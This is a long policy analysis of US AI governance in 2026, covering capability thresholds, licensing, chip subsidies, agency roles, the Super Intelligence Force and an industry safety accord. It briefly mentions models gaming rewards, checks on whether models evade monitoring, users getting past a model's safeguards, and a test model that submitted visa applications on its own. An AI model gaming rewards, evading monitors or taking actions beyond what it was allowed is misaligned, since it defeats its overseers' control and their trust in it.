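Developers need to know which models they must submit. A threshold based on training compute is simple because developers can calculate that compute before training begins. But Bengio, Clare and Prunkl found in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* that the big gains of 2025 came largely without bigger training runs. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* reports that Anthropic trained most of its 2026 Claude models with fewer than 10^26 operations. Biden's reporting threshold of 10^26 operations would therefore have missed those models.

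Benchmark scores measure dangerous skills more directly. However, sshh's *Understanding AI Benchmarks* explains that a score also depends on the model's settings, the tools it can use and how the tester grades its answers. The agency would have to standardize these conditions and give the model the kind of tools a capable attacker would use. A developer also can't measure the score until it has trained the model.

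In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed a different measure, perplexity, as a basis for limits that developers would agree among themselves. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next token in text it has not seen. For each token, the tester calculates −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the correct token. The average is the log-perplexity, and a lower score means better predictions. With natural logarithms, a score of 0.99 means the model typically gave the correct token a probability of about 37%, and a score of 0.76 means about 47%.

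OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* reports that GPT-3.5 had a perplexity of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, and that a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. Pachocki expects more transformative abilities at 0.68 to 0.70, but doesn't know what they will be. Perplexity is appealing because it might help developers anticipate abilities that nobody has yet written a test for. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* quotes a METR employee who thinks perplexity is a better guide than compute alone, because developers keep finding ways to get more from the same compute.

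Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied in December that reinforcement learning can greatly improve a model without changing its perplexity. Reinforcement learning is a later stage of training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks. IT之家 reports that Kaplan compared OpenAI's figures with scores on a broad index of capabilities.

| Model | Log-perplexity | Capability score |
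|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which was more capable. Kaplan also warned that developers could game the measure. A limit would also push them towards more reinforcement learning, Kaplan warned, which can train models to get rewards in unintended ways. Kaplan would combine capability tests with outside auditors, checks on whether a model can evade monitoring, and a delay before developers use a new model to build its successor.

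Pachocki acknowledges that perplexity doesn't capture improvements made after the first stage of training and is hard to compare across companies. OpenAI's published scores come from its internal code, which other developers cannot use. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* notes that Pachocki did not propose a first limit or a date.

Compute and perplexity thresholds have one legal advantage, which is that they don't depend on the content of a model's output on any subject. But a court might find a threshold arbitrary if it covered one model and missed a more dangerous one. Congress could use compute only to determine which developers must notify the agency and run capability tests. The test results would then determine which models need a review. The compute threshold would have to be well below 10^26 operations, so it would cover many harmless models, but a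 notice burdens a developer much less than a month's delay.

### The case against licensing

Some critics oppose licensing however carefully Congress designs it. *Freedom First*, by the libertarian group The Advocates, argues that the largest companies shape regulations through their lawyers and contacts, and that small competitors then cannot afford to comply. A capability threshold would reduce this problem by exempting weaker models. But a small company that built a strong model would need money to keep operating during the review, while a large one could rely on income from its existing products.

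Delay is a drawback even if every model eventually passes. If a developer released four major models a year and each waited 30 days, its customers would spend about a third of the year waiting for a finished product. Rivals abroad would not face the same wait unless their governments had similar rules. Testers could shorten the wait by starting during training, but they would then have to check that later changes had not made the model more dangerous.

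The most serious objection to licensing is that governments could abuse it for political ends. Loesel (2026), in *Washington Doesn’t Need Beijing’s AI Playbook*, argues that a government can extract concessions from a company when it controls the company's access to revenue. One administration might ask for protection against cyberattacks, and the next might ask why a model disagrees with its policies. Loesel points to China, where a registration requirement turned into a licence with political conditions, and recommends voluntary testing by CAISI instead of licensing.

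Loesel was writing in May 2026, before the Commerce Department made Anthropic withdraw Fable 5. That episode weakens the case that voluntary testing protects developers from political pressure, because Anthropic already had a testing agreement with the government. A statute with deadlines and appeals would give a developer more protection than Anthropic had in June. But it would also make government permission a routine part of every major release, and a company that expects to need another licence may be reluctant to challenge a refusal.

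## Which agencies build national AI capacity?

Strengthening a country's AI industry rarely raises the constitutional questions that licensing does, because the government mostly funds, buys or approves things. But the work needs money, land, electricity and skilled people, and no single body controls them all. In the United States, six departments handle the main tasks.

| Task | Main body | Legal basis | Money |
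|---|---|---|---|
| Chip factories | Commerce Department | Defence act for 2021; CHIPS Act of 2022 | $39 billion |
| Tax credit for chip factories | Treasury | Tax code | 35% of eligible spending |
| Power and sites for data centres | Energy Department, with federal energy regulators | Executive Order 14318; permitting law of December 2026 | About $1.9 billion offered for power lines; developers pay for their own connections |
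| AI for science | Energy Department | Executive Order 14363 | National laboratories' budgets, plus $150 million from a 2025 act |
| Military AI | Department of War | Annual defence acts | Annual appropriations |
| Visas for AI scientists | State Department and Homeland Security | Immigration and Nationality Act | Mostly applicants' fees |
| Limits on investment in Chinese AI | Treasury | Emergency powers law; a 2025 statute | Annual appropriations |
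| AI exports | Commerce Department, with federal export lenders | Executive Order 14320 | Loans and insurance |
| Supply-chain coalition (Pax Silica) | State Department | The president's diplomatic powers | Project grants |

### What the AI Action Plan assigned

The White House published America's AI Action Plan in July 2025. Most of it consists of recommendations, each with the agencies that should act on it. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, keeps a public tracker of which agencies lead and support each task. The plan is a policy document, so it gave the agencies no new powers or money.

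The Wilson Center's *America's AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026) checked 103 recommendations against the public record. By 27 August 2026, agencies had completed seven, partly carried out 54 and begun nine. The audit could not verify the other 33, some of which may involve secret work. It counted a recommendation as complete once an agency had produced a public administrative output, such as guidance or a purchasing scheme, so completed recommendations may have changed little.

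The General Services Administration, which buys for the whole government, produced one of the clearest results. It set up a shared service and negotiated agreements through which agencies can get commercial AI. CAISI published tests of Chinese models, including a preliminary test of Kimi K3 with CAISI's British counterpart. Kimi K3 came out in July, so the pause on CAISI's reports did not stop all its work on Chinese models. A programme that shares computing power with academics has supported more than 600 research teams. But no agency has created the market the plan proposed, in which researchers could buy computing power in advance.

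The Wilson Center found the best record on tasks that an agency could finish by issuing a document, and the weakest on tasks that required building something or getting money from Congress.

### Chip factories

In January 2021, Congress gave the Commerce Department the power to fund chip factories, but it provided no money until the CHIPS Act 19 months later. That act provided $39 billion for factories and $11 billion for research. Commerce agrees on milestones with each company, such as finishing a building or reaching a certain output, and pays when the company proves it has met one. If the company misses the final deadline, Commerce can demand its money back.

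The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress, reviewed the programme in August. According to GAO's *Semiconductors* (2026), Commerce had awarded about $31.7 billion to 24 companies for 49 projects, and had paid out $13.1 billion by April. Intel had received $7.9 billion of this, largely because Commerce had dropped Intel's remaining milestones. The other companies had received about $5.2 billion, less than a quarter of what Commerce had promised them.

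The US Commerce Department now counts all six of Intel's projects as complete because the company's spending on eligible costs has matched its award. Yet Intel has delayed the opening of its planned Ohio factory from 2026 to 2030, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Semiconductor Fabrication Facilities Funded by the CHIPS Act* (2026).

The most important site for AI is in Phoenix, Arizona, where the Taiwanese company TSMC makes advanced chips. Its first plant there has been in volume production since late 2024, according to IBTimes UK's *Trump Marks TSMC's Fifth Arizona Expansion Phase* (2026), and TSMC plans ten plants in all. The Korea Times' *Trump to break ground on TSMC's Arizona expansion in US chipmaking push* (2026) reports that the second is due to start mass production in the third quarter of 2027. Trump broke ground on the fifth phase on 4 December 2026 and put the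 company's investment at $365 billion. TSMC told reporters it was still $265 billion, according to The Straits Times' *Trump touts TSMC investment in US chip plant to support AI boom*.

After an AI processor is made, it still has to be joined to its memory in a step called advanced packaging. In October 2025, Nvidia and TSMC showed the first Blackwell wafer made in Arizona, but the wafers still had to go to Taiwan for packaging. Amkor, an American company with a CHIPS Act award, is building a packaging plant nearby but has moved its planned start from 2027 to 2028. Until enough packaging plants open in the United States, a blockade of Taiwan could cut off finished AI chips even if the Arizona factories kept running.

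Claims about the American share of chipmaking use different measures. The United States had about 10% of the world's capacity for all kinds of chips in 2022, down from 37% in 1990. For the most advanced processors, the Semiconductor Industry Association's *Semiconductors Power the Modern World* puts the share at 0% in 2022 and projects 28% by 2032. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick cites the share of the cutting-edge chips Americans use that are made in American factories. He said this was under 2% when Trump took office in 2025 and was heading for 40% and then 50%, according to The Independent's *Trump Puts Lutnick onstage as China Chip Controversy Shadows TSMC Groundbreaking* (2026). Lutnick gave no current figure, but 40% is some years away, because TSMC has one plant running in Arizona and the next is due in 2027.

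The tax credit may matter more than the grants. In 2025 Congress raised it from 25% to 35% of what a company spends on a chip factory, so it is worth $3.5 billion on $10 billion of eligible spending. Lutnick has told senators that a grant of 4% or less of a project's value seems about right, which would be at most $400 million on a $10 billion project. But only factories that begin construction before the end of December 2026 qualify for the credit. Companies therefore have much more reason to start building this month than in January, whatever their production schedule. The CHIPS Act's last yearly instalment for factories covered the 2026 budget year, which ended in September.

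The research programme has gone worse. Commerce cancelled awards worth $7.8 billion of the $11 billion for research. Most of that was for Natcast, a non-profit that was setting up a national chip research centre with 200 member organisations. After consulting the Justice Department, Commerce said that officials had created Natcast in violation of federal law. GAO calculates that the change meant losing at least two years of planning and paying $64 million in closing costs. By July 2026 Commerce had spent only about 5% of the research money.

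### The government as shareholder

Since August 2025, the Commerce Department has often asked companies for shares in return for chip funding. Intel agreed to give the department a 9.9% stake for $8.9 billion, most of which the Biden administration had already awarded. The Council on Foreign Relations counted 43 such deals across the government by the end of July 2026, worth $29.9 billion, according to Mediafax's *Guvernul SUA va deveni acționar în patru companii private*. In October, Commerce announced four more, for $389 million, according to CNA's *US to award $389 million in R&D funds for power semiconductors*.

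Officials argue that taxpayers should share in the profits they help to create. Intel's finance chief also said the deal was meant to discourage the company from selling its factories. Critics include Senator Todd Young, a Republican who drafted the basis of the CHIPS Act and objected that the law was never intended to let the government take a major stake in a company (Nazzaro, 2026, *Commerce Department quietly announces 7 new equity stakes in private companies*). The act provides for direct funding, loans and loan guarantees. Intel warned investors that a court, Congress or a later administration might void the deal.

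An Intel shareholder has sued over the deal. *How Trump Used Chip Funding to Secure a U.S. Stake in Intel* (Kasanmascheff, 2026) describes the complaint, which cites Intel's notes of a call in which a Commerce lawyer warned of unpredictable consequences if the board refused. These are one side's allegations, but if they are accurate, Commerce used a grant Intel had already won to get something Congress had not asked for.

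The shares also give the government little control over what Intel builds, because Commerce must generally vote as the board recommends. The milestones gave it more control, since Intel had to build to get paid. Commerce gave up a way to get factories built in return for a financial investment that may not pay off.

### Electricity, land and permits

The Energy Department owns large, guarded sites, many of them left over from nuclear weapons work, with power lines and room to build. In April 2025 it identified 16 possible sites for data centres, and it chose four for a first round. At one of them, Savannah River in South Carolina, officials have picked a company, Amentum, to negotiate a lease. In July 2025, Executive Order 14318 told agencies to put qualifying data centres on a federal fast track for permits. The first two projects on it were in Richmond, Virginia, and in Ohio. By late August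 2026, the Wilson Center could find no completed data centre or delivered electricity that resulted from the plan.

Congress then passed the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act, which Trump signed on 3 December 2026. It shortens environmental reviews and limits who can sue to stop a project and how long they have to sue. AP's *Trump signs bill to speed up permitting for energy projects* reports that new data centres must have plans to pay for the extra electricity they need or to build their own power plants. Regional grid operators will have to coordinate their planning, according to ABC News' *How bipartisan permitting bill could reshape the energy landscape, including data centers* (2026). Environmental groups opposed the law because it will make fossil-fuel projects easier to develop. Native Americans objected that they will have less say over what companies build on their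 land.

The law got 15 votes from the Democratic side in the Senate and 46 in the House, as the Hindustan Times' *Trump signs bipartisan bill to speed up US energy and infrastructure projects* noted, so it is more likely than an executive order to outlast this administration. Its direct effect on data centres may be modest, because companies building on private land often need no federal environmental review, and local officials decide on zoning. It should help more with the power lines and gas pipelines that supply the sites.

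### Science and the armed forces

Trump's November 2025 executive order launching the Genesis Mission directs the Energy Department to connect the supercomputers, data and automated equipment of its 17 national laboratories, and to train AI models on the results of decades of government research. In one use described in the order, an AI agent would propose an experiment, a robotic laboratory would carry it out, and the agent would use the result to choose the next one. The department had 270 days, until August 2026, to try to show the system working on at least one scientific problem. The order depends on funding from Congress. A 2025 act had already set aside $150 million for preparing the laboratories' data for AI models, much less than the chip programme's funding.

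The Pentagon buys AI with its annual appropriations. In July 2025 it signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Its AI strategy of 9 January 2026 set the goal of giving troops the newest models within 30 days of public release. That goal leaves little time for the military's own testing, and it is hard to reconcile with the Pentagon's attempt a few weeks later to cut off one of its four suppliers. Hendrycks and colleagues also want AI in military command, but they stress careful integration and human control.

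### Foreign scientists and American investors

Congress sets the main limits on skilled immigration. Companies can hire up to 85,000 new workers a year on H-1B visas, the usual route for engineers. Permanent residence is harder to get. About 140,000 employment-based green cards are available each year. People born in any one country can normally receive no more than 7% of them, or about 9,800, so engineers born in India or China wait years for one.

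A president cannot raise these limits but has broad power to suspend the entry of foreigners. In September 2025 Trump used this power to require employers, initially for one year, to pay $100,000 for each new H-1B worker from abroad. A company that pays an AI researcher a million dollars can afford the fee, but a university laboratory usually can't. Homeland Security has also replaced the random lottery for these visas with one that favours higher-paid workers, which should help leading AI companies. The Action Plan includes training for Americans but nothing on admitting more foreign scientists, although Hendrycks and colleagues recommend easier immigration for them as one of their main economic measures.

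The chip programme shows how immigration limits can slow construction. TSMC delayed its first Arizona plant by a year in 2023 because it could not find enough people who knew how to install the equipment. It wanted to bring workers from Taiwan, but local unions objected. They settled that December, with TSMC supporting a training programme and the unions accepting some foreign specialists. The Semiconductor Industry Association expects 67,000 of the industry's new American jobs to go unfilled by 2030.

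The Treasury regulates outbound investment, and since January 2025 its rules have barred Americans from many investments in Chinese companies that develop advanced chips, quantum computers or AI. American investors often bring contacts and management advice, which Chinese start-ups may find harder to replace than cash. An investor generally may not fund a Chinese developer whose model took more than 10^25 computing operations to train, and must notify the Treasury of a deal if the model took more than 10^23. The rules were originally based on a declared national emergency. In December 2025 Congress gave them their own statutory basis, extended them to other adversaries, and gave the Treasury 450 days, until March 2027, to write new regulations.

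### Selling American AI abroad

Under the American AI Exports Program, groups of companies offer foreign buyers a complete package of chips, data centres, models, security and applications. The Commerce Department chooses which packages get government support, and two federal lenders, the Export-Import Bank and the Development Finance Corporation, can provide credit and insurance. The aim is to have other countries build on American technology before they commit to Chinese suppliers. Commerce had received 78 applications by late August 2026 but had not publicly selected any package, and neither lender had announced financing for one.

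The State Department leads Pax Silica, a coalition it launched in December 2025 to secure the supply of everything AI depends on, from minerals to finished chips. No country can make an advanced chip alone. The Netherlands builds the most important chipmaking machines, Japan supplies many of the chemicals, and China refines most of the rare earths. At the coalition's second summit, in June 2026, 35 countries signed a statement on AI. Signing was easy compared with what a crisis might require of members, such as sharing scarce minerals or refusing a profitable sale to China.

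### Where the aims collide

The US Commerce Department both promotes chip sales and licenses them. On 3 December 2026 the Senate Banking Committee voted to subpoena Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick over how Nvidia's chips had reached China. The next day he appeared with Trump in Phoenix to celebrate the chip industry. Senators want to know why his department blacklisted the data-centre company Megaspeed only in November, months after Secretary of State Marco Rubio had briefed Lutnick about a former executive's suspected contacts with Chinese intelligence. The Independent reports that Lutnick will testify on 17 December and that he says he has nothing to hide. The delay alone does not show that Commerce put sales first, because the Justice Department was also handling the case.

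There is a reasonable case for keeping both jobs in one department. The same engineers can judge which chips are dangerous and which factories the country lacks, and other departments already vote on licences. The industry adds that the two aims depend on each other, because new American factories might not be profitable without foreign sales, which made up more than 70% of its revenue in 2025 (Opportimes, 2026). That argument is weaker while demand is booming. World chip sales in March 2026 were 79% higher than a year earlier, so for now companies can find other buyers for many of the chips they can't sell to China.

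The export programme makes the conflict sharper. One Commerce office may help a company sell an AI package to Malaysia or Indonesia, while another has required a licence for the package's chips since November. Commerce also now owns part of Intel and decides its export licences, so refusing one could lower the value of the government's shares.

The location of AI infrastructure can also make it easier to attack. Developers save money by putting many chips at one site with its own power plant, which the new permitting law encourages them to build. Such a site can keep running when the public grid fails, but it gives an attacker a single target. The Energy Department's remote sites fit the advice of Hendrycks and colleagues to keep AI infrastructure far from cities. TSMC's campus goes against that advice because it would put 12 factories and packaging plants in one of the largest cities in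 the country. It is still safer than relying on Taiwan alone, since an attacker would have to disable plants on both sides of the Pacific.

### A safety measure or fuel for a race?

Trump told a crowd in Phoenix that "whoever wins SI wins", referring to superintelligence (RealClearPolitics, *Trump Warns*, 2026). The Action Plan also describes a race for "global dominance". Hendrycks and colleagues support many of the same measures but warn that such a race endangers every state, including the leading one.

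Supporters of a build-up can argue that it makes the country safer. A government with its own chip supply would be under less pressure to fight over Taiwan or to act in panic during a blockade. National laboratories that use advanced AI every day will have staff who can test it. A country with a comfortable lead can also delay releasing a dangerous model without losing that lead, while one barely ahead may feel it has to release it.

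Critics argue that new American data centres give China reason to speed up its own programme, because Chinese officials cannot see what the data centres are computing. The United States then has reason to respond. Domestic chip factories may also make Taiwan less safe, because China might expect the United States to fight less hard for the island if Americans no longer need its chips.

Some of these measures intensify this race more than others. A packaging plant in Arizona makes the chip supply more secure without necessarily increasing the world's total, and better visas for safety researchers threaten nobody. Vast new data centres and a 30-day goal for military use look much more like a bid for dominance. The lead improves safety only if someone is willing to give up some of it to proceed more cautiously, and the executive order on frontier models leaves that choice to the developers.

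## Who coordinates the agencies?

More than a dozen federal bodies are each responsible for part of the work described so far, and only the president can give orders to all of them. Trump addressed his memorandum of 5 June 2026 on AI in national security to 15 officials, from the Secretary of State to the head of the government's personnel office. Three days earlier, Executive Order 14409 had put three departments jointly in charge of a framework for testing models. When several bodies share a task, each can assume that another is doing it, and a company may get different instructions from each of them. Representative Don Bacon, a Republican, similarly complained in May 2025 that the Pentagon had plenty of senior officials but "too little clarity in who is responsible for what", according to Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions*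 (2026).

The withdrawal of Anthropic's Fable 5 model in June 2026 shows how officials improvised. *Inside the whirlwind 24 hours* (Cai and Haslett, 2026) reconstructs the episode for Politico from the accounts of anonymous officials. On Thursday 11 June, two days after the release, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told the White House that users could get round the model's safeguards. By Friday morning, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross and the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, were discussing what to do, with Bessent joining remotely on his way to Houston. Bessent and Cairncross had several tense calls with Anthropic's chief executive. None of the three officials ran an office that could test the model, and none ran the Commerce Department, which sent the order that afternoon.

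### A testing role for each agency

The Biden administration tried to divide responsibilities among the agencies in advance. In October 2024 it issued a National Security Memorandum, later known as NSM-25, that gave each agency a role in testing frontier models.

| Body | Role under the 2024 memorandum |
|---|---|
| AI Safety Institute, now CAISI (Commerce) | Unclassified tests for cyber, biological and chemical risks and for models that act on their own; main contact with developers |
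| NSA | Classified tests of hacking ability |
| Energy Department | Nuclear and radiological tests, with first results within 30 days of receiving a model |
| Homeland Security | Advice on designing and interpreting biological and chemical tests |

Other agencies had to send the institute their test results within 30 days. Under the Executive Office of the President's *National Security Memorandum on AI* (2024), if any agency found that a model could seriously harm the public, the institute would normally tell the developer and recommend a fix. A company would therefore deal with one technical office instead of several agencies, though developers' participation was still voluntary.

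Trump's June 2026 memorandum cancelled NSM-25 after 19 months. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) said the old memorandum had burdened agencies with "ideological mandates" and left the armed forces dependent on single suppliers. Both complaints concern how the government uses AI, and so does most of the new memorandum. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) offers willing developers help against spies and distillation, and tells agencies to coordinate their dealings with companies "when practicable". Its public text doesn't make any one office responsible for warning a developer about a dangerous model, though a classified annex might.

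The Fable episode began six days later. The old rule might not have changed the outcome, because a president can ignore a memorandum, but it would have given Anthropic's engineers an obvious place to send their evidence.

### An adviser in the White House

Trump's first coordinator was David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advised him on AI. An adviser can speak to the president directly and settle a dispute between departments in one conversation, but has no legal power over those departments. The arrangement also depends on one person. Sacks was a special government employee, a status meant for people who work no more than 130 days a year. He left when his allotted time ran out, according to El Cronista's *What is Trump’s ‘Super Intelligence Force’?*.

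Trump then gave the job to Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence. Clayton has a large staff and access to secret intelligence, which Sacks's job did not provide. But he also has to run the intelligence community.

### The Super Intelligence Force

In September 2026 Trump suggested an "AI Force" and compared it to the Space Force, a branch of the military that Congress created in 2019. Graham (2026) noted in *Trump wants an ‘AI Force.’ What would that actually look like?* that Trump gave few details of its mission, authority or place in the government. On 4 October he announced a task force, which needs no act of Congress. It reports to Trump and Wiles, according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*.

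Clayton chairs it. The three vice chairs are Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC); Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer; and Scott Kupor, who runs the Office of Personnel Management. The members include Vice President JD Vance and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, while Sacks and former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice take part from outside the government, according to the Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*.

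All four leaders trained as lawyers, and Mint's *From Jay Clayton to Andrew Ferguson* describes careers in law, finance and technology companies, but none in AI research. Clayton once chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates financial markets, and Kupor helped build Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI companies. They know how regulators and investors think, but they will need other people to tell them whether a jailbreak is serious. Oddly, none of the four comes from Commerce, the department with both the specialist AI testers and the export powers officials used in June.

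The Force adopted its charter at its first official meeting, on 15 October. *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) explains that this gave it 120 days to report to Trump, so the report is due around 12 February 2027. The report will cover dangers to banks, energy, transport, farming, water and emergency services, as well as biological threats, civil liberties, standards for advanced models and the costs of excessive regulation. It will also consider whether the law should require AI companies to report security breaches, hacking and jailbreaks to the government. According to Yeni Şafak's *White House forms task force to assess AI risks*, Clayton's office has said it wants to rely on voluntary standards, so a recommendation for compulsory reporting would be a change of direction.

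At the same meeting, the Force commissioned a study from the President's Council of Advisers on Science and Technology, a group of outside experts. The study will cover cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity and dual-use applications, and "model control and accountability". The last topic could include loss of control, which the government's current tests barely cover. The leaders did not discuss new laws or rules, according to a White House account cited in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026).

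The Force has also begun to deal with incidents. *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) reports, citing a State Department spokesman, that the Force took its first "action" after a model Anthropic was testing submitted visa applications. The leaders then warned all AI companies that they would not tolerate "delayed notification, inadequate corrective action, and a failure to take responsibility". Michael is building a system for companies to give early warning of hacks and jailbreaks, and Clayton and Cairncross run a working group on the companies' September accord.

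The White House has released little about the Force's budget, staff or powers. A task force normally cannot give companies orders, so its leaders have to use the powers of their own offices. Ferguson's commission can demand documents and sue over unfair or deceptive business practices, Michael can influence what the Pentagon buys, and Kupor can help agencies hire technical staff. Clayton directs intelligence gathering, but the intelligence agencies have no general authority over American companies. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, objected that the Force lacks a lasting strategy authorised by Congress.

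Groups like this can easily lapse. The Pentagon's Responsible AI Working Council, which brings together the department's offices and armed services, did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025 because its organisers were busy with other work. Four Pentagon organisations told GAO, Congress's auditor, that they had problems during this gap that closer collaboration could have eased. By February 2026 the office behind the council had filled only three of its ten posts. Military Times reported GAO's warning that the council could lapse again because it had no charter setting out members' responsibilities or how often to meet. The Force does have a charter and the president's attention, but its leaders all have other full-time jobs and may lose interest after the 120-day report.

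### The Justice Department's own task force

Attorney General Todd Blanche set up a second body, the Super Intelligence Task Force, in a memorandum of 13 October, and the Justice Department announced it on 5 November. The task force coordinates criminal and civil cases involving AI, sorts out overlapping investigations, recommends priorities and is the department's contact with Clayton's group. Bracewell's *The Implications Of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) reports that it has absorbed an AI task force from January 2026 that was challenging state AI laws in court. The FBI and several of the department's divisions, including national security and antitrust, send representatives.

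When the task force asks, prosecutors are supposed to notify it when they open an AI investigation, and again before they bring charges or settle. They can skip this in an emergency, such as an imminent threat to the public, according to ExecutiveGov's *DOJ Stands Up Task Force to Counter AI Misuse*. The law firm Bracewell expects the notices to slow some investigations, even though prosecutors don't seem to need the task force's approval. It also points out that a company's lawyers will have officials to approach besides the local prosecutor.

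This group, unlike the White House one, belongs to a department that can prosecute people. It can coordinate a case against a smuggler or a hacker who used AI, but it can do little about a developer that releases a dangerous model without breaking any law.

### What the companies promised

The administration relies mainly on the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of 29 September 2026 to address developers' own conduct. Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia signed the two-page document with Trump. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign it.

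The companies agreed to four layers of control over frontier models, which Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, set out:

1. The company monitors what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, during training and after release. This includes cyber, biological and chemical risks, and making sure that models do not break into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that this monitoring works and that staff fix the problems it finds.
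3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that the company acts on them.

The accord had no deadlines until the Force met the companies on 3 December. The companies then agreed to form the internal team, hire the auditor and announce a plan for technical controls by 31 December 2026. They are to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027. They also "will aim to" have the board committee meet by that date to review compliance, according to the White House statement quoted by CNA. SpaceX took part in the talks because it now owns xAI.

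These dates require the companies to set up a process, which is easier than showing that their models are safe. Stan (2026) noted in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. A company could hire its auditor on 31 December and still have no findings to show the board a month later. The internal standards are due a month after the auditors are hired, so the auditors may also have to start before anyone has agreed what they should measure. Anthropic and OpenAI already let groups such as METR examine their work, but it is unclear whether those groups would count as auditors.

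### Can the companies police themselves?

Trump called the accord "morally binding" and said that AI companies should police themselves. There is a serious argument for this, because the companies employ most of the people who understand frontier models and can change their controls as soon as a new danger appears. If they meet their deadlines, their minimum standards will be in place about four months after the signing, whereas the review steps alone for a federal regulation can take eight months. The signatories also accepted that turning the commitments into law may eventually make sense, so a voluntary trial could show Congress which controls are worth requiring.

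Clayton has compared the approach to finance, where the SEC and the Federal Reserve worked out risk models with the industry. The comparison fits the accord's design, since large banks use much the same layers of internal control, audit and board oversight. However, bank examiners oversee those layers and can penalise a bank whose controls fail. In 2002, after Enron collapsed with false accounts that its auditor had approved, Congress also created a regulator for the auditors of listed companies. Companies under the accord choose and pay their own auditors, and no regulator checks the auditors' work.

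The accord has no enforcement mechanism and does not cover the rest of the industry, as Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) pointed out. The FTC, however, has long treated false privacy promises as deceptive, and it could try the same argument against a company that publicly promised an audit and never held one. Ferguson has already opened an investigation into several leading AI companies over possible unfair or deceptive practices. But the commission would have to show that the promise misled consumers in a way that mattered to them, which is harder for a pledge to the president than for a claim in an advertisement.

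The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, criticises the accord from the other side, arguing that it endangers the companies. No agency is responsible for judging whether a company has complied, and no threshold defines failure, so the government can decide afterwards what the promises meant. Michael's statement that export controls can keep companies in line makes this worse, because a company may sign or obey for fear of a penalty that no rule describes. Cato calls this informal pressure by officials "jawboning", and warns that a future president could use it against a company whose model seemed too "woke".

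Anthropic persuaded a California judge to block the Pentagon's ban on contractors, so Cato overstates the case when it says that companies cannot turn to the courts. Cato's argument is stronger for informal threats, which are harder to challenge. A published standard and a named official to apply it would address much of this criticism, even if the scheme remained voluntary.

Michael's support for export controls also creates a practical problem, because companies would report jailbreaks through the system he is building. According to Stan, Michael has ruled out Anthropic's return to the Pentagon. A company that finds a fault in its own model has to consider what he might do with the report. Aviation officials separated reporting from punishment in 1976. Pilots report mistakes to NASA, which has no power to punish them, and the aviation regulator generally waives penalties for unintentional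 violations that pilots report within ten days.

### Five ways to organise the work

The government could keep the task force or replace it with something more permanent. The last two rows of the table show two versions of a powerful specialised agency, like those the United States created for nuclear weapons.

| Design | Speed | Expertise | Secrecy | Accountability | Survival of a change of government |
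|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task force | Starts within days; acts through other agencies | Borrowed | Good, through its members | Weak; answers to the president | Poor |
| White House office | Starts within days, or months if Congress creates it | Small staff | Good | Weak, unless the Senate confirms its head | Good only with a statute |
| Lead agency | Starts within weeks | Good where testers already work | Strong at the NSA, weaker at Commerce | Moderate; Congress can question its head and cut its budget | Moderate |
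| New regulator | Takes a year or more to open, then can act in a day | Good if it can pay enough | Moderate, because it must give reasons | Strong; courts can review its orders | Strong |
| Atomic Energy Commission type | Takes years, then acts directly | Strongest, with its own laboratories | Strongest | Weak, because secrecy hides mistakes | Strong |
| Arms control agency type | Takes a year or more; works at the pace of diplomacy | Strong on treaties and inspection | Good | Moderate | Strong |

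Suppose a security company reports late on a Thursday that it can make a popular model write working attack code. Clayton could convene the task force that night, and the warning might have come earlier through Michael's reporting system. The task force would then have to ask the NSA to test the claim and Commerce to write any order. Without an agreed procedure, the next 24 hours could go much as they did in June.

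A permanent White House office could write that procedure in advance, specifying who tests the model, who calls the company and who decides. Congress created such an office for cybersecurity in 2021. Its head, the National Cyber Director, needs Senate approval, and the office remained in place when Trump succeeded Biden. Cairncross held that post in June and was on the calls with Anthropic, but an office can prevent confusion only if the president and the chief of staff let it run the response.

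Under the lead-agency design, testers would try the jailbreak on harder targets over the weekend and show the developer the results. Officials already divide work this way after a major cyberattack, under a 2016 presidential directive. The FBI leads the pursuit of the attackers, Homeland Security leads the effort to help the victim, and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence leads intelligence support. For AI, Commerce is the obvious choice to lead because it has both CAISI and the export-control office, though it also promotes the industry's sales. The NSA knows more about hacking and is better at keeping secrets, but outsiders could hardly check its judgement.

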